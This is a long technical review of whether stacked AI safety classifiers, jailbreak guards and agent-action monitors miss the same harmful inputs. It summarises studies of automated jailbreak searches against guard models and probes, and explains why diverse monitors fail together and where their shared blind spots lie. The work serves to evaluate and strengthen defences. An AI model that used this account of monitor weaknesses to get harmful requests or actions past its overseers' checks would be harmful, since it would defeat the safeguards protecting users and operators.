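The covariance was negative in the second program and slightly positive in the first. Even in the first, one reader and one tester would outperform two people using the same method. With only eight faults per program, the exact values mean little, but the paper also proves a general result. If two applications of method A leave as much undetected as two of method B, then on average one of each leaves no more than either pair. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

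E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ √(E[θ_A²] × E[θ_B²])

If a pair of probes has the same joint miss rate as a pair of judges, a developer who knows nothing else should prefer one probe and one judge. This assumes that the two classifiers miss independently of each other on any given input, which may not be true of classifiers with a common origin.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986) describe the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had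 to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version.

Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million random inputs. They counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, and if failures were independent, we would expect about 126. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5 against a threshold of 2.33.

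By their counts, a version failed on an average of 702 of the million inputs. Two versions chosen at random both failed on about 13, which is 36 times the 0.36 expected if their failures were independent. Even so, a second version would have caught 98% of the first one's failures. Adding a third reduced the number of shared failures to about one. The reduction was this large because even the hardest input made only eight of the 27 versions fail.

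Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where they should have compared the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. This shared mistake made two or more of their versions fail together on only eight inputs. Yet in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report that many coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. An engineer who compares two designs on paper can therefore predict shared failures that don't occur or miss ones that do.

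They wrote that reply because Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of multi-version programming, and several of his former students had attacked the experiment. The critics called the programming "casual" and the testing inadequate. They considered the problem too small for real diversity, since its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages for a later UCLA study. They also said that the programmers in the UCLA study, unlike those in the experiment, had rarely made identical mistakes.

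Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA study that had published failure rates. They said their specification was short because it let the programmers choose the algorithms, whereas the longer specification prescribed them and so reduced diversity. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided more often than expected by chance.

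This is one side's account of the dispute, but it includes a replication that is hard to dismiss. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 versions on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Those programmers had followed a development method close to UCLA's. Some of the criticism still applies, since the programmers were students and the programs were short. The experiments are good evidence that separate development doesn't produce independent failures, but much weaker evidence of how much the failures would overlap in another project. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

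Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, think people misread the experiment when they later cited it as a reason to avoid multiple versions altogether. In every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were more reliable on average than single versions. Among the 27 versions, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups did worse than some single versions.

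### What AI classifiers have in common

Separate teams of programmers at least start from a blank page. Two safety classifiers may descend from the same base model, or from models that learned from much the same web text. Their developers may have used the same public jailbreaks as training examples, or had the same larger model label the data. Such classifiers aren't independent draws, and the joint miss rate gains a third term:

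joint miss rate = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) + average covariance of the two misses on a given input

The third term is zero if A and B miss independently on each input. It is positive if they have inherited the same flaw, because they then miss some inputs together more often than we would expect from the difficulty of those inputs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford.

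When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models, but a developer who picked them for diversity would have gained almost none.

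In a regression on the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, agreement was only 2.2 points higher for two models from the same company, but about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Strong models thus tended to make the same errors even when different companies had built them.

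This measure doesn't carry over to safety verdicts. A classifier can be wrong about a harmful input only by passing it, so two classifiers that both miss it always "agree". The study is evidence that models tend to err in similar ways, but it doesn't report a joint miss rate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that does carry over. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

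CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones and 1 for models that always agree. The researchers calculate agreement from the probabilities that each model assigns to every answer, so two nearly undecided models don't count as opposites merely because they favor different answers. When the only data are yes-or-no verdicts on harmful inputs and both models have the same miss rate, CAPA equals φ.

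Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and choosing a model with an unusual architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Similarity and marks still had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for the judged model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that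 checks an AI agent's work may likewise accept errors that it would have made itself.

Classifiers can also fail together because they see the same evidence. The attackers who had a model call chemical reagents "food flavorings" would have deceived any classifier that read only the reply, whatever its base model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a subtler version of this within a single model. The model's errors on different questions showed no detectable pattern when it answered each question independently, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Two judges given the same badly worded policy could develop the same weakness in this way.

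Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to cause joint failures. Instructions that severely conflicted in meaning made them 4.3 times as common, with an interval of 3.4 to 5.9. Giving every model the same wrong evidence had a modest effect on an older panel of models and no effect distinguishable from zero on a newer one. Two tests contradicted Zinner's prediction that varying the source of evidence would reduce joint failures more than replacing one of the models would. The results suggest that a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants to redirect a model) may endanger a panel of judges more than an ordinary factual error in what they all read.

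### Separating difficulty from a shared flaw

Classifiers' mistakes can become more correlated as the models improve, even if developers are not copying one another. In the earlier example, 1% of inputs have a θ of 0.9. If the other 99% start with a θ of 0.1, each classifier misses 10.8% of harmful inputs and φ is 0.07. If better training then lowers θ on these easier inputs to 0.001, φ rises to 0.81, even though the classifiers are no more alike in design. φ rises because the classifiers make far fewer scattered mistakes, so most of the mistakes that remain are on the same hard inputs.

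To find out whether two classifiers miss the same inputs because those inputs are hard or because the classifiers share a flaw, an analyst has to hold difficulty constant. The simplest way is stratification, sorting inputs into groups of similar difficulty and measuring φ within each group. In the example, φ is 0.81 overall but zero within both groups, so difficulty accounts for all of the overlap. If 88% of the hard inputs had been missed by both classifiers, when their separate miss rates predict 81%, the difference would point to a shared flaw.

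Grouping inputs coarsely captures only part of the variation in their difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues sorted the 16 faults in the railway experiment into two classes, according to whether they involved a particular feature of the track layout. Two code readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults, compared with 18.1% if they missed faults independently. Calculating from the two classes instead of the individual faults gives 20.7%, which accounts for only about 40% of the excess. The calculation assumes that the readers have no flaw in common, so the rest comes entirely from differences in difficulty within each class, though an analyst might mistake it for a common flaw.

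Partial correlation avoids groups by using a difficulty score D for each input. If r_AB is the correlation between the errors of A and B, and r_AD and r_BD are their correlations with D, the correlation that remains is

r_AB·D = (r_AB − r_AD r_BD) / √((1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_BD²))

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.7 with the difficulty score. The correlation left after controlling for difficulty is 0.02. If the score is noisier and its correlation with each is only 0.6, that figure rises to 0.22. A poor measure of difficulty can therefore make A and B appear to share a flaw even if they don't.

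Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty and ability together. In the two-parameter version,

chance that model m gets item i right = σ(aᵢ(sₘ − dᵢ))

where sₘ is the model's ability, dᵢ the item's difficulty, aᵢ how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ the same squashing function that a probe uses. The analyst subtracts the predicted chance from each actual result and correlates what is left.

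Zinner fitted such a model to the answers of 395 language models to 27,842 questions. Before the adjustment for difficulty, the median CAPA between pairs of models was 0.498. After it, the median correlation between the residuals was −0.018, which suggests that difficulty explained nearly all of the typical overlap. CAPA and the residual correlation are different measures, so the difference between the two figures doesn't give the exact size of the drop. In a second test, with ten models and 1,500 new questions, a small overlap of 0.068 remained between models from different families. When Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed, the groups had almost no relation to which companies had made the models.

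*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Among the leading models, deviation scores on 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, and controlling for each question's average deviation lowered it only to 0.84. This estimate deserves less weight than Zinner's because it comes from so few tasks. Goel and colleagues also judged that difficulty wasn't an important confounder, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But their finding is about why similarity grows with accuracy, and doesn't show how much of the similarity at a given accuracy comes from difficulty.

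Errors on individual inputs are easier to see when models give numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the averages of two different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed little, so bad labels were not the main cause here, although they had produced Chen's apparent joint failures. Asking the same judge several times and averaging its answers would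 reduce the scatter but not the shared error.

### The answer depends on who defines "difficult"

With only two classifiers, none of these methods can distinguish an input that is hard for classifiers in general from one that both miss because of a shared flaw. If A and B both miss an input, their verdicts don't show whether other classifiers would have caught it. The analyst needs to test more classifiers, and the result depends largely on which ones they choose.

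Suppose ten base models each have a blind spot that covers a different 1% of harmful inputs, and every classifier misses exactly the inputs in its base model's blind spot. Classifiers A and B have the same base model, so they both miss the same 1%. Three analysts measure difficulty on three different panels.

| Panel used to measure difficulty | θ of the inputs that A and B miss | Joint miss rate that difficulty predicts | Left over as a shared flaw |
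|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on the same base model | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| Classifiers on two base models, including A and B's | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Classifiers on all ten base models | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Each analyst has done the calculation correctly. But if every model in the panel shares a flaw, they all miss the affected inputs, and the flaw can't be distinguished from difficulty. For example, if nearly all current language models have had little training in a rare language, an item-response model fitted to them will assign high difficulty to the affected inputs. Zinner's near-zero residual is therefore compatible with a flaw common to most of the 395 models. Similarly, difficulty averaged over strong and weak models can fail to account for what is hard for strong models in particular, which might help explain a figure as high as 0.84.

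A further problem arises if the difficulty score includes A's and B's own misses, because adjusting for it then removes part of the overlap that the analyst wants to explain. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which studies errors that a model repeats across languages, has this problem and treats its adjusted figure as a lower bound. One remedy is to score each input without the model being assessed. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) defines difficulty for each model as the share of the other models that answer correctly. With four models, that score can take only four values, so it sorts questions very coarsely. An analyst comparing two classifiers would have to leave both out of the score.

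Human annotators can provide a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models. Kohli's study of nine judges used the disagreement among 100 human annotators, and much of the overlap between judges remained on items where the annotators mostly agreed. But inputs that are hard for people may not be hard for models. Most people can't read a request in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, but a language model may read it easily. An obvious threat in a rare dialect could be easy for people to recognize and hard for a model.

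### Why the cause matters for repair

A developer who knows the cause of the joint misses can choose a remedy. In the example with ten base models, replacing B with a classifier built on any other base model would cut the joint miss rate from 1% to zero. The widest panel is the most useful for this decision because it shows that other classifiers catch what A and B miss. With the narrow panel, the developer would have dismissed the same inputs as hard.

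If classifiers on every available base model miss the same inputs, buying a classifier from another company won't help. The developer might add examples of those inputs to the training data, or give one member evidence that the others lack, such as the earlier conversation or the result of running the code. A different kind of member may also help, as the railway experiment suggests. The remaining option is to send suspicious cases to human reviewers, who are slow and expensive but may find different inputs hard.

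Shared misses let the same amount of harm through whatever causes them. In the example where 1% of harmful inputs are hard, the classifiers' misses are independent within each level of difficulty, so the correlation adjusted for difficulty is zero. The pair still lets through 0.81% of harmful inputs, but a developer who entered the adjusted correlation into the joint-miss formula would predict 0.01%. A safety estimate therefore needs the unadjusted correlation.

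It also needs the right mix of inputs, because Var(θ) depends on how often each kind arrives. An attacker who learns which inputs are hard will stop sending the others. If every attack comes from the hard 1%, difficulty no longer varies and φ falls to zero. The two classifiers are then statistically independent, but each misses 90% of the attacks, so together they let through 81%.

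## What has been measured on jailbreak defences

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards to see whether the same jailbreaks get past them. They published the study in August 2026 and revised it substantially in November. The safeguards protected two open models from 2023: Vicuna-7B, which complies readily with harmful requests, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses most of them. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

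Five of the safeguards can block a prompt. Two are filters that check only the surface of the text, one for improbable wording and the other for unusual tokens. A third is a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and the other two are probes, one on a middle layer of the protected model and one on an early layer. The remaining two safeguards change what the model receives. A refusal-priming prompt encourages the model to refuse. A perturbation aggregator has the model answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt, then returns an answer that matches the majority decision to refuse or comply.

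For each safeguard and request, an automated search looked for a prompt that would pass the safeguard and draw a harmful answer from the model. A separate language model graded the answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times with different random numbers. As a control, they also ran it three times against each model with no safeguard.

An attack succeeds only if the safeguard lets the prompt through and the model then complies. The results therefore combine the safeguard's misses with the model's failures to refuse, and φ measures the extent to which attacks succeed on the same requests. With no safeguard, 74% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded. The guard model cut that to 3% and the perturbation aggregator to 65%. With each of the other five safeguards, the rate was between 72% and 75%, within the margin of error of the rate with no safeguard.

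### Three questions about overlap

When an attacker chooses the prompts, "missing the same attack" can mean several things. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that developers tend to treat as one.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker get the same requests past each safeguard? | Aim a separate search at each one and compare which requests succeed |
| Do two safeguards miss the same prompt? | Run both on an identical set of prompts |
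| What gets past the assembled stack? | Aim one search at all the members together |

The first two questions can have different answers because a prompt that gets past one safeguard may not get past another. Correlations from separate searches therefore can't be used in the formula that links φ to the joint miss rate.

### Agreement without any safeguard

In the separate searches on Vicuna, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen pairs that didn't include the guard model. Two runs against undefended Vicuna had an average φ of 0.62, so we can't conclude from that range alone that quite different safeguards share a large weakness. At a φ of 0.62, about 67 of the 100 requests succeed in both runs, 19 in neither, and 14 in only one.

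Five of the fifteen pairs were above 0.62, the highest by 0.03. The three comparisons behind the control figure ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that no pair is distinguishable from two runs of the same attack. A φ near 0.6 is far from zero, so they don't conclude that the safeguards are independent. The test could also have been too imprecise to detect a moderate shared weakness, because the 95% interval for a typical pair was 0.34 wide.

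The control is informative only if the searches are separate. In an earlier version of the study, searches against different safeguards shared their random numbers, so the searches against two safeguards that never intervened would be identical, and the safeguards would appear to fail together. Yang cites the first version's range for φ, 0.30 to 0.75.

On Llama-2 the control was too unstable to use, and only about 15 of the 100 requests succeeded without a safeguard. Comparing the first two runs gave a control value of 0.50, which no pair exceeded, and this seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. Comparing the third run with the first two gave 0.24 and 0.17, so the control no longer supported that conclusion.

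Pairs that included the guard model had a φ between 0.01 and 0.11 on Vicuna. These low values come mostly from the difference in attack success rates within each pair, rather than from diversity. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the guard model and 72% against the likelihood filter, and with those rates φ can't exceed 0.11. That pair's φ was 0.11, so nearly every request that succeeded against the guard model also succeeded against the filter.

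### How much of the overlap difficulty explains

To find out how much of the overlap came from difficulty, Alotaibi and Ahmed scored each request by how often it succeeded against the undefended model, then calculated partial correlations. On Vicuna, the average φ for the fifteen pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, it fell 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187.

The remaining correlation is weak evidence of a shared flaw, because the difficulty score is noisy. The score comes from three runs, so it can take only four values. If the members shared nothing except difficulty, adjusting for a three-run score would still leave a partial correlation of about 0.19 on Vicuna, where undefended runs agree at 0.62. That is slightly more than the study found. On Llama-2, where undefended runs agree at only 0.30, it would leave about 0.15.

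Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference between 71% and 34% to the models. They argue that when an attacker can succeed on almost every request, most of the variation comes from differences between requests. But the poorer difficulty score on Llama-2 would also account for much of the difference.

The first version had stratified by difficulty instead. After correction for multiple tests, only one pair, the two probes, still showed an association. When the researchers recalibrated the thresholds, a different pair showed one, and regrading the answers also changed which pairs did. They withdrew the claim that safeguards of the same type share a particular weakness.

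### Grader noise

When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same answer to the automated grader twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. Two safeguards that produced identical answers could therefore be graded differently, which would make them look more diverse than they were. To prevent this, the researchers gave identical answers a single label and took the majority of five gradings.

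Grading the same answers five times made it possible to separate the grader's noise from the randomness of the attack. Splitting the five gradings into two groups and comparing the resulting labels gave an average φ of 0.93. The equivalent figure for repeated attacks was 0.62, so randomness in the attack's search mattered much more than randomness in the grading.

The grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where attacks had succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most of the safeguards. A second grader from another developer graded these answers instead and judged 167 of the attacks successful.

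One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdict. They agreed with the grader on 79% of sampled answers where its five gradings were unanimous, but on only 56% where the gradings were split. Substituting the human labels lowered the control from 0.62 to 0.59 and left no pair above it, so the main comparison still held. The difference between 3% and 74% is also far too large for grading errors to explain, but small differences among the weaker safeguards are less certain.

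Benchmarks for guard models have a similar problem. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard model that checks replies, reports a review of 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of that model. About two thirds were real errors, 19% came from mislabelled examples, and 18% came from disagreements over policy. Some fell into more than one group.

### When both members see the same prompt

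Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the members on identical inputs. They collected the 800 final prompts from one run of all eight searches, seven against the safeguards and one against undefended Vicuna, and gave every prompt to every member and to the model without a safeguard.

| Member | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Attacks that succeeded | φ with the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | not applicable |
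| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a φ of 1 with each other because neither blocked anything, so both returned the model's own answers. Without the undefended control, a tester might conclude that a text filter and a probe have exactly the same blind spot. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the lower of the two members' correlations with the undefended model predicted the pair's φ to within 0.04, so most of the pairwise figures added little to what the table already contains.

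The number of prompts a member blocks can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with the undefended model was still 0.97 because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its φ fell to 0.52 because many of those prompts would have succeeded.

### The assembled stack

A developer who has tested each member of a stack separately can predict how often attacks on the whole stack will succeed by counting the requests that succeeded in every search. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared that prediction with the results of direct attacks on the stack.

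| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Measured by direct attack | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven members | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Llama-2, without the guard model | 1% | 6% | 5% |

With the guard model present, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison. On Llama-2, the seven-member stack let through none of 300 attempts. Without the guard model, the stack on Vicuna was ten percentage points worse than predicted, though still better than its strongest member. The researchers also attacked four two-member stacks, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

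Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between members, but chance in the searches may explain much of it, because searching against six members separately gives six chances to fail on a request by bad luck, while searching against the stack gives only one. Each of two undefended runs on Vicuna succeeds on 74% of requests, but both succeed on only about 67%, so the prediction falls below the true rate even when there are no safeguards to interact. For the pair of probes, the prediction was also 67%, and the assembled pair let through 75%.

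The first version of the study found the opposite. Separate tests without the guard model predicted a 19% attack success rate, but the direct attack found no prompt that passed all six members. The researchers noted at the time that this might reflect the limits of their search. A failed attack gives only a lower bound on what a more capable attacker could achieve.

### False alarms in the assembled stack

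Each harmful request in the benchmark has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. On its own, Vicuna refused 8 of these 100 harmless prompts. With one safeguard added, the number refused stayed at 8 for either surface filter but rose to 26 for the guard model and 39 for the refusal-priming prompt.

Sixty of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one of these single-safeguard systems, compared with an expected 81 if the refusals had been independent. Overlap in false alarms helps by reducing the number of harmless prompts refused, but the assembled stack refused 83, consisting of those 60 and 23 more that no single-safeguard system had refused.

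Interaction between the defences is a better explanation for this gap than chance, since no search was involved and all three runs gave the same result. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change what the model processes, so the probes read altered activations. On 400 prompts from another collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the stack refused 99.5% (398), compared with the 90% predicted from the separate tests.

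The extra members were therefore not worth adding on Vicuna. The guard model alone let 3% of attacks succeed and left 26% of the matched harmless prompts unanswered. Adding the other six members cut successful attacks to 2% but raised unanswered harmless prompts to 83%. These harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, each member's threshold was set to block 1% of general instructions, and that rate was a poor guide to the result on the matched prompts. At that setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of them.

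### How the choice of attack changes the results

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the Vicuna test with a different automated search, which tried a median of 24 prompts per request instead of 720. It succeeded only 22% of the time against the undefended model, as one might expect with fewer prompts. But it succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the larger search. Fifty-five attempts got past the guard model only with the smaller search, and six only with the larger one. An attacker who ran both would have succeeded on 21% of attempts.

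The comparison with the undefended control gave the same result as before. Two undefended runs of the smaller search agreed at 0.30, and only one of the fifteen pairs without the guard model exceeded that, by 0.03. The search size made more difference to the practical advice. A developer might keep only the guard model based on the larger search, but in the smaller search the guard model and the perturbation aggregator each let 19% of attacks succeed.

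The likelihood filter varied even more, blocking all 100 prompts from one kind of attack and none of the 100 from another at the same threshold. Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test attacks.

A miss rate or a φ therefore applies to a particular combination of safeguard, attack and model. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend reporting all three. They also suggest treating the diversity measured against a weak attacker as an upper bound, since a stronger attacker may find weaknesses that the members share.

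### Measurements on current guard models

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are a poor guide to ensembles of strong classifiers. Both protected models are old, and most of the ensemble members had almost no effect at their chosen thresholds. The one strong member failed on only nine of the 300 attacks in the main search. The study also doesn't estimate χ(u) or λ. Its correlations on Vicuna describe failures that happen most of the time, and φ can be very different when misses are rare.

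*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven newer safeguards for Google's Gemma-4-31B, with no attacker searching for weaknesses. Four read the text of the request: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three read Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe (which learns how much weight to give each token), and Latent Guard, which compares the activations with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. At the threshold used, each safeguard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

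Karne prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, varying how explicitly they stated the aim. Gemma answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect. A version counted as answered if Gemma complied at least once in eight attempts. For 344 requests, Gemma refused the bluntest version but answered a softer one. The table shows how many of these got past some of the monitors, with φ calculated from Karne's counts.

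| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 177 and 245 | 166 | 126 | 0.51 |
| Linear probe and attention probe | 270 and 259 | 231 | 203 | 0.45 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 177 and 153 | 108 | 79 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and linear probe | 153 and 270 | 129 | 120 | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 153 and 261 | 118 | 116 | 0.03 |

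Across all 21 pairs, φ ranged from about zero to 0.51. Monitors of the same kind often overlapped substantially, while gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy, was close to independent of Latent Guard. Part of that independence may be noise, because gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, and random changes lower its correlation with every other monitor. The selection of requests may also lower φ, because all 344 share an important feature and so probably vary less in difficulty than harmful requests in general.

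Combining monitors brought little benefit once Karne held false alarms constant. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 108 harmful requests and flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. With its threshold loosened to the same false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. At a false-alarm limit of 1%, the pair missed 163, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153.

Karne argues that the monitors miss the same kinds of request. At a shared false-alarm rate of 1%, fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence predicts, but for most of those pairs the excess was within the margin of error. Independence would have made little difference to the best pair, which would still have missed about 149 requests. Tightening both thresholds to share one allowance of false alarms added more misses than the overlap did.

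The monitors' overlap with the model's own refusals matters more for safety. On the indirect versions, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered. WildGuard caught 63% of the refused requests and 47% of the answered ones. Gemma answered 53% of these requests and WildGuard missed 46% of them, so 24% would get past both if their failures were independent, compared with the 28% that did.

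An experiment on Qwen3Guard suggests why it misses indirect requests. Karne left the text of these requests unchanged but shifted the guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt versions. This raised the share of answered requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A random shift of the same size had no effect, while a shift learned only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guard evidently responded to blunt wording as well as to harm.

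Two human annotators checked 100 sets of rewrites. One judged that the versions asked for the same thing in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. Karne then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness, which raised the share of held-out answered requests it caught from 24% to 89%. The joint misses were therefore at least partly a shared flaw that training could correct, although the experiments inside the guard covered only one model.

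Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a similar overlap between a filter and the model it protects. The filter used the attention patterns of Llama-3.1-8B and was trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Of 100 jailbreak attempts, 27 succeeded without the filter. The filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attempts (42.5%) but only four of the successful ones (14.8%). Of the prompts it let through, 35% produced harmful answers, compared with 6% for a filter that was trained on which attacks had succeeded and let through the same number. The number of successful attacks was small, but the same pattern, with failed attacks blocked more often than successful ones, also appeared on other models and with a second judge.

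*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports larger counts of joint misses. Llama-3-8B answered 366 persuasively worded harmful requests that both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 had missed. Gemma-3-12B answered 411 such requests, and Qwen3-8B answered 568. Joint misses are therefore easy to find for some current guards, but counts alone can't show whether the guards miss more of the same requests than their separate miss rates would predict.

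In Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a small guard model allowed far fewer successful attacks than either did alone, while combining two guard models of different sizes produced only a modest improvement. This fits the weaker correlation, described earlier, between the probe's scores and the guard model's. The larger improvement is evidence that the probe added useful information. But because the combination averaged the scores instead of using a veto rule, the result doesn't show how often both classifiers would miss the same attack.

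## What has been measured on monitors of AI agents

An AI agent can delete a database or pay an invoice in a single step, so some developers have monitors check each action before it runs. A monitor can be a rule filter that reads only the text of the action, or a language model that compares the action with outside records. Two studies from October 2026 measured whether differences between monitors make it rarer for them to miss the same harmful action. Yang compared a rule filter with language-model judges that read the same actions. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) gave monitors different evidence about the same payment.

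### A rule filter and four judges

Yang used 1,119 actions from three collections. Monitors should block 560 of them, allow 379, and only warn about the other 180, which Yang left out of the error counts. Unlike in Alotaibi and Ahmed's jailbreak study, no attacker adapted the inputs to get past the monitors.

The rule filter has 174 text patterns and comes from an open-source tool that sits between an agent and the software it controls. Yang (2026) explains in *AgentTrust* that the tool targets accidental damage by overeager agents and common ways of disguising dangerous commands. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often named the threat.

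The table shows five of the ten pairs. It counts an action as missed if the monitor would have let it run.

| Pair | Missed by each, of 560 | Joint misses expected if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 49 |
| Rule filter and Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 |
| Rule filter and Haiku | 75 and 59 | 8 | 9 |
| Rule filter and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 13 | 10 |

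Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. They missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rule filter and Opus missed the same 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. The median φ was 0.34 for the six pairs of judges and 0.002 for the four pairs that matched the filter with a judge.

Yang also converted each pair's joint miss rate into an effective number of independent members (n_mult). Under a strict definition of a miss, which includes actions sent to human review, pairs of judges had an n_mult of 1.22 to 1.44, while the rule filter paired with one judge had 1.86 to 2.09. Complete overlap would have given 1.01 to 1.17, depending on the pair. Adding a judge from another company made little difference. DeepSeek's model, tested on two of the three collections, scored 1.26 to 1.34 with each of the other judges and 1.83 with the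 rule filter.

A developer who already had three judges would have gained more from adding the rule filter than a fourth judge. Under the strict definition, 19 to 32 harmful actions got past all three judges, depending on which three. The rule filter caught 17 to 28 of those, and the fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

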